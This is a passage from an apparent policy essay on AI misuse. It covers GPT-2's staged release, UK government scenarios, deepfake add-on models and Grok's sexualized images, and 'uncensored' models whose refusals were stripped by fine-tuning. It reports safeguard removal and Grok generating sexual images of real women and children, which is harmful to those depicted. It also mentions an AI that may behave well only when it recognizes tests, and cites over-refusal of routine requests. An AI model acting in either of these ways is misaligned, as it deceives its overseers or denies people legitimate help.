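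Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorted possible misusers into three tiers: unskilled people with few resources, programmers able to build a harmful product, and well-funded groups such as those backed by states. They monitored online forums where the first two tiers gather and found discussion of misuse, but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI, like Bostrom's physicist, could not explain its caution without drawing attention to the danger.

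### The replication

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published one. In *OpenGPT-2*, written with two colleagues, they reported that neither of them had experience in language modeling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from other researchers, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most tests.

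The students were decentralized actors, but they depended on a large company for their computing. Google supplied it through a program for researchers, and it was worth about $50,000 at cloud prices.

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being hard, but that a great many people could do what they had done. They also wanted to help people detect machine-written text, because large language models were the best tool for that. Solaiman and colleagues add that the students published partly to show that replication was possible. Bostrom had imagined a person like this, who would give away a secret to prove that nobody could keep it.

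Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but other researchers persuaded him not to. Such a model soon became public anyway, because it took only one capable person willing to publish. OpenAI and the people replicating its model also communicated poorly. The Brown team tried several times without success to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, while OpenAI complained that it could learn little about the progress of replications.

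OpenAI released the full model in November, mostly to complete its test of staged release and to help people build detectors for generated text. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and readers found the largest version's output only slightly more credible than the previous version's. Other developers had already released larger models by then.

### What the delay achieved

OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months, but a public equivalent existed after about six. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described the model and released a smaller one. Costs then kept falling, and by May 2024 anyone with a rented server could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

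Six months is a poor guide to later models, however. Two students could match a frontier model in 2019 because the computing cost only $50,000. At today's prices, only other well-funded developers can end a laboratory's monopoly by training a comparable model, but a leak can end it much sooner. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service in 2022, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. Some developers now plan a short delay from the start, such as the two weeks planned for the weights of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in 2026.

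Defenders of GPT-2's staged release judge it by what people did with the time it provided. Researchers measured bias, tested how well readers and software could spot generated text, and built a detector that was about 95 percent accurate. OpenAI published a template for sharing models with outside researchers. Grover's creators also released their model in stages, and Hugging Face kept some of its models private. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later recommended that outsiders audit models during staged releases and suggested a neutral board to decide who gets early access.

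It is much less clear that the delay prevented any harm. Forum users did little with the smaller versions, which suggests that GPT-2 was not yet useful enough to them. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly the two lower tiers of misusers. Well-funded groups could wait for the full release or train their own model, and OpenAI had little chance of observing them. This voluntary measure by a single laboratory therefore worked mostly against the weaker actors.

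### The forecasts against the record

The five-year horizon of the 2018 report ended in early 2023, and its forecasts have fared unevenly.

Brundage and colleagues doubted that limiting the spread of code would be enough to stop misuse. GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion both support this view. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by less than a year, so the year or two that criminals needed in the WannaLaugh story looks slow.

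The 2018 forecast was that synthetic speech could become indistinguishable from real recordings. In 2024, about a year after the period the forecast covered, Microsoft reported that its VALL-E 2 system had reached human parity from as little as three seconds of someone's speech (Clark, *Import AI 377*). Microsoft did not release the system.

Machines could write credible news within a year of the forecast, but the large wave of AI propaganda that Kokotajlo also expected did not arrive. The report's example of fake video was a state leader appearing to make inflammatory remarks, but the first fake videos to spread widely were pornographic, and they appeared while Brundage and colleagues were still writing. They saw early that intermediaries matter, and added a passage on how Reddit and other sites had cracked down, judging that this had probably slowed the less sophisticated users.

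**Crime and hacking.** In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In a survey they cite, 62 percent of people at a security conference expected one within 12 months. Nearly two years later, OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 had found only discussion of spam and phishing. Criminals and state-backed groups have since used AI for fraud and hacking, so the forecast was right that attackers would use AI, but its timing was probably too early. The prediction that attacks would become harder to trace is difficult to check, because investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI.

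The forecasts of physical attacks depended less on AI than on cheap hardware. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that the Islamic State was already attacking with drones flown by people. Later drone attacks would therefore not by themselves confirm a prediction about AI.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* expected developers and regulators to increasingly restrict access to powerful systems. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-2 within a year, and selling access through the developer's own servers became normal for closed models. But other developers published their models' weights, which removed the limits on those models.

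The report therefore did well on the prominence of small actors and the kinds of harm they might cause, but less well on timing. Clark later drew a similar lesson from GPT-2. In *Import AI 375* (2024), he recalled that he and his colleagues had made "some very confident claims" about AI safety and policy. In passages quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), he compared forecasting AI to trading, where people can be right about what will happen but have little chance of predicting when. Clark had been an early supporter of regulating the training of large models. He still wanted governments to monitor AI more systematically, as the GPT-2 announcement had recommended, but now urged extreme caution in giving them new powers, because governments rarely give powers back.

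## The UK government's 2023 scenarios and its 2026 revision

GO-Science wrote its first five scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. In June 2026 it published a second set, which used much the same method and also looked ahead to 2030, so the two sets can be compared directly. One of the biggest changes between them is the role of open-source developers.

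### From 32 combinations to five stories

The team began with 27 uncertain factors, such as the supply of chips and the level of global conflict, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, ownership and access, safety, the extent of AI use, and geopolitics. For each one, GO-Science described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. In one outcome for ownership and access, big technology companies own most models and sell them through their own services. In the other, start-ups and open-source developers flourish, models need less computing power, and more people run them locally.

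Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team used a technique called morphological analysis, checking every outcome against every other and discarding combinations that did not fit together, which left 13. Experts then voted to help pick a final five that were diverse and interesting, so a scenario could be chosen even if it was unlikely. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed to the project.

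These experts thought open access fitted best with slow progress, because small developers can catch up when the big laboratories stop pulling ahead. They thought tight control fitted best with fast progress, which would probably require enormous amounts of data and computing power. Two of the five chosen scenarios break this pattern. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" has the top score for both capability and access, and "AI Disappoints" has the bottom score for both.

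### The five futures of 2023

In three of the scenarios, big companies have the best AI. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", technology firms sell specialized systems that replace workers in fields such as accounting and transport, and the public turns against them. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a large laboratory launches a system it calls AGI, and evaluators cannot tell whether the system behaves well only because it recognizes the tests. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing.

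Open-source developers drive the plot of "Unpredictable Advanced AI". In 2025 a conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips, and only the big laboratories can afford what is left, so open-source researchers work on methods that need less computing power. Several well-known developers leave the laboratories to join them because they worry that a few companies hold too much power. In the late 2020s this community combines several narrow systems into highly capable autonomous agents, which the laboratories had not fully anticipated. The laboratories take a few weeks to catch up, and hostile actors use the agents in the meantime. By 2030 intelligence services know of terrorists using the agents to develop bioweapons. Academics use the same agents to discover vaccines and energy-storage materials.

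Without the open-source community, neither the breakthrough nor the crisis in this scenario would happen. Decentralized actors have more influence over events here than in any of the earlier texts on states and laboratories. Their role is also unusually ambitious because they invent the capability themselves instead of altering a model that a company has published.

In the "AI 'Wild West'" scenario, AI is spread among many kinds of actor. Big laboratories compete with start-ups and open-source developers, and authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models. The systems are only moderately capable, but there are too many for the authorities to keep up with. Criminals clone voices and faces to commit fraud, and foreign states steal trade secrets.

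GO-Science also listed possible 2025 events that could lead to this future. In one, add-ons designed for phishing and identity theft with open-source language models appear on the dark web. In another, companies around the world start buying AI products from authoritarian states, and some British users adopt them because they are cheap and advanced.

The second of these was a good guess. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost far less to train than its Western competitors. But GO-Science's scenario treats open-source developers and authoritarian states as separate suppliers, with the states offering commercial products. It does not include a Chinese company that gives its models away.

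The office also tested the scenarios with 32 members of the public. Most liked "AI Disappoints" best because society and jobs survived in it. They found "Unpredictable Advanced AI" largely plausible, and some felt it was already starting to happen. One objected that "the fact everyone can use it is too much".

### What the experts expected of open source

*Future risks of frontier AI*, published in October 2023, reports that the experts GO-Science consulted thought, on balance, that open-source models would not catch up with the leading laboratories. Academics and open-source communities lacked the necessary money, skills, data and computing power, and the cost of training a leading model was likely to rise as models grew. An average academic group could not obtain enough computing power even to run or fine-tune an open-source model. GO-Science expected the leading companies to catch up quickly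 if the open-source community did make an important advance.

There were two main caveats. The first was that new methods might give similar performance with much less computing power, which is how the breakthrough happens in "Unpredictable Advanced AI". The second was that Meta, which could afford to compete with the other leading companies, was publishing its models.

GO-Science should have given Meta's example more weight. The cost of training a frontier model rules out volunteers and academics, but it does not stop a rich company from training one and publishing it. This was easy to overlook because GO-Science used "open source" both for a community of developers and for any model with freely available weights. *Future risks of frontier AI* names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among the companies likely to develop frontier models, and suggests Amazon and Apple as possible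 newcomers. Neither list includes a Chinese company.

The experts were literally right that open-source models would not catch up, since closed models have stayed ahead. But by 2026 GO-Science estimated that an equivalent open-weight model followed after around three months. It considered this delay long enough to matter in a race between developers, but "almost nothing" for society's adoption of AI. An official who read the experts' prediction in 2023 could easily have concluded that open-source models were a minor problem.

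The scenarios were more useful here than the expert judgment because two of the five required officials to plan for powerful AI being widely available, regardless of how likely the experts thought that was.

### States that could do harm but not prevent it

The 2023 scenarios leave out new British policy by design, so it would be unfair to say simply that they overrated states. Most of the experts GO-Science consulted believed governments would have to act to control the risks. Leaving that action out made all five scenarios difficult, and the team deliberately included no benign one.

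Foreign states mostly make matters worse in these stories. They race one another, spy, and fight in ways that interrupt the chip supply. International cooperation makes some progress in "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" and "AI Disappoints" but doesn't solve the main problems. The scenarios are therefore reasonable evidence of how much damage the writers thought states could do, but poor evidence of how much they thought states could prevent.

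The policy advice that accompanies the scenarios helps to fill this gap. GO-Science warned that if highly capable open-source models appeared, laws might need to cover anyone who develops or uses them, not only large technology companies. Such laws would reflect how these models spread, but regulators would have a vast number of people to watch. GO-Science also told policymakers to consider ways to track, control or shut down the models after release, which is much harder once the weights are public.

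### What changed in 2026

GO-Science prepared the second set with the government's science and technology department and the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. They kept the original uncertainties but renamed most of them. For example, "safety" became "security", and "ownership, access and constraints" became "distribution and model access". They also made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty.

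The last of these changes altered the substance as well as the name. In 2023 the open end of the scale meant small developers, low investment and modest computing needs. In the 2026 version, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and open-weight models are about as capable as closed ones. An open future no longer depends on small developers finding a cheap method, because large companies can bring it about by publishing the weights of expensive models.

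GO-Science matched each new scenario to its closest predecessor. The scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and a high access score means AI is widely available.

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | 2026 successor | Capability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | Merged into Take-Off | 5 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | Take-Off | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 |
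| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | Open Frontier | 1 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | Slow Burn | 1 | 3 (2 in the annex) |
| – | – | – | Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 |

The scores are approximate, as the two figures for Slow Burn show. The baselines also differ between the old and new sets, because a capability score of 1 in the new set still means AI well beyond that of 2026.

The biggest loss is "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which GO-Science merged into "Take-Off" because the two overlapped, especially on the danger that AI systems pursue goals of their own. "Take-Off" keeps that danger but has no open-source breakthrough. Open-source developers led one of the two most capable futures in 2023, but states and their companies control the only one left in 2026. In "Take-Off", a partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the most advanced systems from 2029, while China has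 nationalized its AI industry. Notable developers have stopped publishing weights, to guard against theft and misuse. America's close intelligence allies get limited access several months after the US government, and the public waits several months more.

### Open Frontier

Widespread access now appears mainly in "Open Frontier", the successor to "AI 'Wild West'". In this scenario, conflict disrupts supply chains after 2028 and computing power becomes scarce. Businesses find that they can do most of their work with open-weight models, which are cheaper and need less computing power. The market value of the leading closed developers falls, and by 2030 American, European and Chinese suppliers compete on fairly equal terms. Chinese systems are the default outside the United States and Europe, and Western regulation has little effect on them.

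GO-Science gives this future more advantages than its predecessor had. Companies can adapt good models at minimal cost, middle-sized countries depend less on the United States, and outsiders can examine the models more thoroughly. But users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the models, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. Criminal groups and states run automated hacking campaigns that last for weeks.

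"Open Frontier" describes the supply side in detail, with named countries, falling share prices and a reason for businesses to switch. It gives the removal of safeguards half a sentence, which describes it as easy but doesn't identify who does it, making it a "happening" in the terms used for the Shell case. None of the narratives in either set gives a role to the sites that host models. An official who tests a policy against "Open Frontier" will think about Chinese suppliers and criminal gangs, but will have to add hobbyists and hosting sites independently.

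### A concentrated frontier and a crowded second rank

The evidence behind the new scenarios supports part of the experts' reasoning in 2023. GO-Science expects the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and it expects a few companies to keep dominating the frontier until 2030. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, has 92 percent of the market for graphics processors. But the experts missed that high costs at the frontier are compatible with wide access just behind it. GO-Science now expects many capabilities there to become commodities, available from many suppliers.

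China accounts for much of this change. According to GO-Science, China has led in open-weight systems since DeepSeek's release. The office now counts DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot among the main frontier developers and describes them as "effectively public-private partnerships". If that is right, much of the spread of AI to ordinary users begins with companies that have close ties to a powerful state. American policy has also moved toward open weights, with a government plan that encourages more releases.

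States also do more in the new scenarios, because the team left out only British policy. In "Augmented Growth", dangerous incidents persuade allied countries to agree on safety standards, and defensive AI stops most large attacks. This is the clearest example in either set of scenarios of governments helping to prevent harm, but they struggle to enforce the standards worldwide, and dangerous systems could still spread.

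The new set also allows the capability lag to grow or shrink. GO-Science points out that a six-month lag matters less when progress is slow. In "Transformation Economy", where two American companies hold nearly the whole market, open-weight models trail by about 18 months but still give attackers significant help.

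## Open image generators and sexual deepfakes, 2022 to 2026

The hobbyists and hosting sites missing from GO-Science's scenarios already mattered in image generation by 2023.

Stability AI's Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. According to ActuIA, the London start-up gave about 1,000 researchers access in August 2022 and released it to the public on August 22. Anyone with a good enough home computer could run it. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, saw one crucial difference from OpenAI's closed generator DALL-E: Stability AI had "released the whole thing".

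People pointed out the danger before the public release. On August 18, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that Stable Diffusion lacked the filters that kept DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. The weights leaked that month, but this made little difference because Stability AI had already said in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that a public release would follow soon.

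### A market in add-on models

Hobbyists soon began to customize the generator with add-on models, small files made by fine-tuning that change what it draws. Many of these files add a painting style or a fictional character. Others reproduce a real person's likeness, and people use these to make deepfakes, realistic fake images of someone identifiable.

Civitai opened in November 2022 and became the main place to share add-on models. It raised $5.1 million in funding led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It later let users offer "bounties", paid in a virtual currency, for a model of a chosen style or person. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one bounty for a private person with no significant online presence.

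Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case of harm through hobbyists because outsiders can trace most of the steps that lead to it. An add-on model on a public site has an uploader, a download count, and usually a named target. Stability AI supplied the base model, but hobbyists chose the women to target, without direction from the company or any state. The harm is also easier to establish than with a language model that might help a criminal, because the fake image itself injures the person it depicts.

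### What the Oxford study counted

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured this trade in *Deepfakes on Demand*. They collected the public records, up to December 2024, of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They then hand-labeled 15,349 reasonably popular models from Civitai and Hugging Face, all variants of Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open-weight generator. They compared their findings with the sites' rules. For ethical reasons they generated no images.

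Researchers found 34,439 "Celebrity" models, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times. Some of the targets were not well known, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In the set they labeled by hand, about 2,080 models depicted real people, and 96 percent of those people were women. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Companies' release decisions thus affected how quickly hobbyists uploaded models.

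All of the "Celebrity" models came from only 2,804 users. Half of them shared a single model each, and the other half, about 1,400 people, made 96 percent of the total. One user made 975. Tips for all these models came to roughly $1,500, so the users were not doing it for money paid through the site.

Download counts do not show how many sexual images people made. Among uploaders, 14.5 percent tagged their model "sexy" and far fewer used explicit terms, but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise a sexual purpose. Hawkins and colleagues also missed anything people shared in private groups.

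Civitai's rules restricted the images on display but did not clearly forbid a model that could make sexual images of a real person, as long as its sample images were not explicit. Hugging Face had stricter rules but still hosted almost 200 such models. Civitai did much better at keeping out models designed for child abuse imagery. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload them, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on either site meant to produce photorealistic images of minors. A host could therefore keep a category of model off its site when it tried.

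### Abuse imagery of children

Offenders who could not use Civitai shared models elsewhere. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds child sexual abuse imagery and has it removed, saw 202 models on one dark web forum in December 2025. Some reproduced the likenesses of known victims. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) attributes the rapid spread of AI-made abuse imagery to cheap add-on models, and warns that these models are very hard to remove because people can share them privately and use them offline.

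In the first half of 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation identified 6,310 AI-made images that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse, 40 percent more than in all of 2025 (Pandey 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Girls appeared in 98 percent of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

The comparison with 2025 is a little misleading because offenders had been turning to video. The IWF found 3,443 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its total for images and videos rose 14 percent, to 8,029, which implies that still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. The 2026 increase is therefore measured from a low year, though 6,310 in six months is still a far higher rate than in 2024.

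AI-made images were about 1 percent of the abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation acted on in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The counts depend on what analysts find, and they do not separate images made with hobbyists' models from images made through a company's service. They are better evidence that the problem is growing than of who is responsible for which share of it.

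### Payment companies and Civitai

Before 2025, the most effective pressure on Civitai had come through a supplier, OctoML, which ran the service that generated images on the site. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML introduce radical new measures to stop abuse* reported that OctoML executives knew that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". Both companies tightened their controls after journalists investigated, but Civitai kept hosting models of real people.

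In 2025, payment companies put pressure on Civitai. The site banned some extreme content, made models of real people harder to find, and ended payments for them, but this did not satisfy its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site would stop taking card payments on May 23, so users would no longer be able to buy its virtual currency or start memberships by card.

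On May 22 Civitai announced that it was removing every model and image of a real person, even if the content was innocent. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", which had given the site until the end of the week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* notes that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Those laws may have influenced the payment companies too, so states deserve some of the credit. But the payment companies set the deadline, and they are not among the main actors in any of the scenarios described above.

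Many users moved their models to a similar site, Tensor.Art. In July it "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, again because of payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* concluded that the makers of such models were running out of easy places to put them.

That month, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face more than 5,000 of the models that Civitai had banned. This is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban probably reduced the number of models that were easy to find, but it could not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

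### Hugging Face in 2026

Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown. When the news site Transformer sent the company links to offending models in July 2025, Hugging Face removed some and left others. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that most of the users from its earlier investigation still appeared to have accounts, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content.

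Transformer also found one user with more than a dozen add-on models explicitly intended for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. The targets included the former cabinet official, sitting members of Congress from both parties and a top American judge. Hugging Face did not respond before publication.

In July the research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven produced fake nudes without the testers trying to get around a safeguard, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). AI Forensics wanted Hugging Face to filter requests to these tools and scan their output. The company can do this when people use the tools on its site, but not when they have downloaded the models. On July 30 the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter asking Hugging Face's chief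 executive what he would do about the problem.

Hobbyists made the political models, but a company with annualized revenue of $100 million hosted them and offered them to the public. Journalists had told the company about the problem a year earlier.

### Laws on images, then on tools

Legislators began with the people who share fake images and only later turned to the people who make the images or supply the tools.

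| Measure | What it covers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Sharing intimate deepfakes without consent | Offense in force from January 2024 |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Signed May 19, 2025; removal duty from May 19, 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Creating intimate deepfakes of adults, or asking someone to create them | Passed June 2025; offense in force from February 2026 |
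| UK Crime and Policing Act | AI models made to generate child abuse imagery, and nudification tools | Passed in spring 2026; ban on nudification tools still awaiting implementation in June |
| EU amendment to the AI Act | AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse imagery | In force July 27, 2026; ban applies from December 2 |

Civitai's ban came three days after the president signed the Take It Down Act and a year before platforms had to comply with its removal rules. Those rules covered images but not the models that make them. When Transformer investigated, neither the United States nor Britain had an explicit ban in force on distributing tools like those on Hugging Face.

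The EU ban is the broadest. It prohibits selling or supplying a system that is designed to make such images or that lacks reasonable measures to prevent them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Regulators will have to decide what measures are reasonable for an open-weight model, since its users can remove them.

By July 2026 US authorities had seized several websites that hosted deepfakes, according to jitendra.co's *Most Hugging Face image editors*, which summarizes reporting by WIRED. In September the British regulator Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images. But the largest enforcement cases of the year concerned a company's own chatbot.

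### The Grok affair

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. Grok had a public account on X, and on December 29, 2025, X added a feature that let users alter real photographs. People began asking Grok to undress women and children in photos, and it posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

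Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the following nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualized images of women.

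The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a higher figure. It classified a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days and judged 65 percent to be sexualized, which implies a total of about three million. Its count included men and children as well as women, and anyone shown in underwear or swimwear. It found 101 sexualized images of children in the sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few in the sample, chance alone could put that estimate off by a fifth. The estimate is also not comparable with the IWF's 6,310, because IWF analysts assess each image against the law.

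On January 8, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X said the account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly refused requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still available.

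Weak precautions at the company help explain the affair. Large platforms in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three reports had mentioned Grok. She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### Hobbyists and a large company compared

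| | Add-on models of real people | Grok's account on X |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the tool | 2,804 uploaders on Civitai | One company |
| Recorded volume | 14.9 million downloads of models in about two years | 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualized |
| First major restriction | 30 months after Civitai opened | 10 days after the feature appeared |
| Main outside pressure | Payment companies | Governments and public outcry |
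| What the restriction missed | Other sites and downloaded copies | Grok's app and website |

These figures count different things, and nobody knows how many images people have made at home with add-on models. That total could be larger than Grok's, but Grok's burst of public images had no precedent. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

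Grok also reached people who would never have installed an image generator or looked for an add-on model, because they only had to reply to a post. Small companies offer similar convenience. beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from those stores and found that 109 could make deepfake nudes.

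This weakens the thesis that the scenarios were wrong to concentrate on leading companies. Removing Grok's new feature would have prevented most of the images on X, since the users who asked for them had no equally easy substitute, whereas removing the busiest uploader from Civitai would have left 97 percent of the "Celebrity" models in place. In the scenarios, companies mostly cause harm by racing toward very powerful systems, but xAI caused it through weak filters on a consumer product. Competition may still have played a part. Vergnolle argues that xAI neglected safeguards for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, which fits both the race model and Kokotajlo's 2021 story.

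The remedies support the thesis better. X could restrict Grok's public account at once, but Civitai could not recall downloaded models. The practical issue with hobbyists' models was how hard they would be to find, and hosting sites and payment companies influenced that more than governments did. Omitting these intermediaries looks like a more serious fault in the scenarios than omitting hobbyists, because a planner who knew only about the hobbyists would have had thousands of people to pursue and no obvious place to start.

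Governments had more leverage over X. Several opened investigations within days, and Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok. X then introduced its second round of restrictions, but did not say why. Formal penalties take much longer. Ofcom began an investigation in January that could lead to a fine of up to 10 percent of X's worldwide revenue, and it was still publishing updates on the case in October. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December, the week the new EU ban took effect.

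## Language models with their safeguards removed, 2023 to 2026

### The LLaMA leak

Hobbyists began altering language models in large numbers in the spring of 2023, a few months after they had started customizing Stable Diffusion. On February 24, Meta had announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It prohibited commercial use and gave the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating.

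Meta's arrangement resembled the 2018 malicious-use report's idea of sharing sensitive results only with trusted organizations. It lasted about a week, because it took only one person with access to leak the files. Even without the leak, hobbyists would have had to wait only until July 2023, when Meta itself published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, and let most businesses use them.

LLaMA was not trained to refuse requests, so at first it had no safeguards to remove. Universities and hobbyists then fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's closed chatbot, and the new models learned ChatGPT's refusals along with its useful answers. Anyone who holds a model's weights can undo its refusal training, and by May 2023 people were publishing "uncensored" versions that rarely refused.

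### Why people remove refusals

Eric Hartford, a software engineer who made some of the best-known early versions, explained his reasons in an essay that May. He argued that ChatGPT's refusals reflected the outlook of one American company, and that people with other cultures or politics might want something different. He also argued that novelists need villains, and that a person can be curious about how a bomb works without wanting to build one. He believed that a model running on his own computer should do what he asked. His technical argument was that people who want to give a model their own rules would rather start with one that doesn't already follow someone else's.

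The complaint about needless refusals had some basis. The chat version of Llama 2 became notorious for refusing to explain how to "kill" a computer process, a routine way to stop a frozen program. Refusals caused more serious trouble in 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), the safeguards on American models hindered the company's defense, and it turned to a Chinese open model instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that defenders can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, but security staff do need to handle dangerous code.

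Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, quotes the developer of a program that removes refusals, who says it simply turns a model into "an answering machine".

These arguments show that models refuse some legitimate requests, which is a reason to train them to draw better distinctions or to give verified defenders wider access. They give less support for offering everyone a model that refuses nothing, because people who strip a model's safeguards usually remove the justified refusals along with the mistaken ones. A commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a pilot test of how readily AI models would help terrorists. The major models generally did poorly, but the altered open-weight models had almost no safeguards left.

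### What 10a Labs counted

In September 2026 the research firm 10a Labs published *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the most detailed survey so far of who makes and distributes these models. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories, which are pages where users store a model or dataset. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the repositories and reject about 30 percent as irrelevant.

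That left 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They included 3,471 altered models in their original form and 8,164 repackaged copies, which people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. The rest were 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets for malicious uses. About 41 percent of the entries had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop and far smaller than a frontier model.

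The researchers did not check GPT-5's sorting by hand or measure how often it was wrong. They also left out private collections and Chinese hosting sites such as ModelScope, so the true total is probably higher.

Earlier counts had produced different results. 10a Labs cites two studies from 2025. Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 uncensored models, and Lin and colleagues, studying cybercrime, trained software on a small set of examples and used it to identify 11,000 such models. In May 2026 the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

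| Count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj, 2025 | Uncensored models on Hugging Face | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Models that software identified as uncensored | 11,000 |
| 10a Labs, to March 2026 | Original altered models only | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs, to March 2026 | Originals, copies, blends and datasets | 12,360 |
| WYSU, May 2026 | Models altered by one popular method | More than 6,000 |
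| Stokel-Walker, July 2026 | Models carrying any of three common labels | More than 6,500 |

The figure of 3,471 looks low beside the earlier ones mainly because 10a Labs separated originals from copies. Counts based on labels miss altered models whose makers did not use the label. None of these numbers measures how many people use the models. However, WYSU's two figures come from the same site and suggest roughly tenfold growth in two years.

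Sokhansanj also tested the models and found that they complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests, so an "uncensored" label does not guarantee that a model will comply with every such request.

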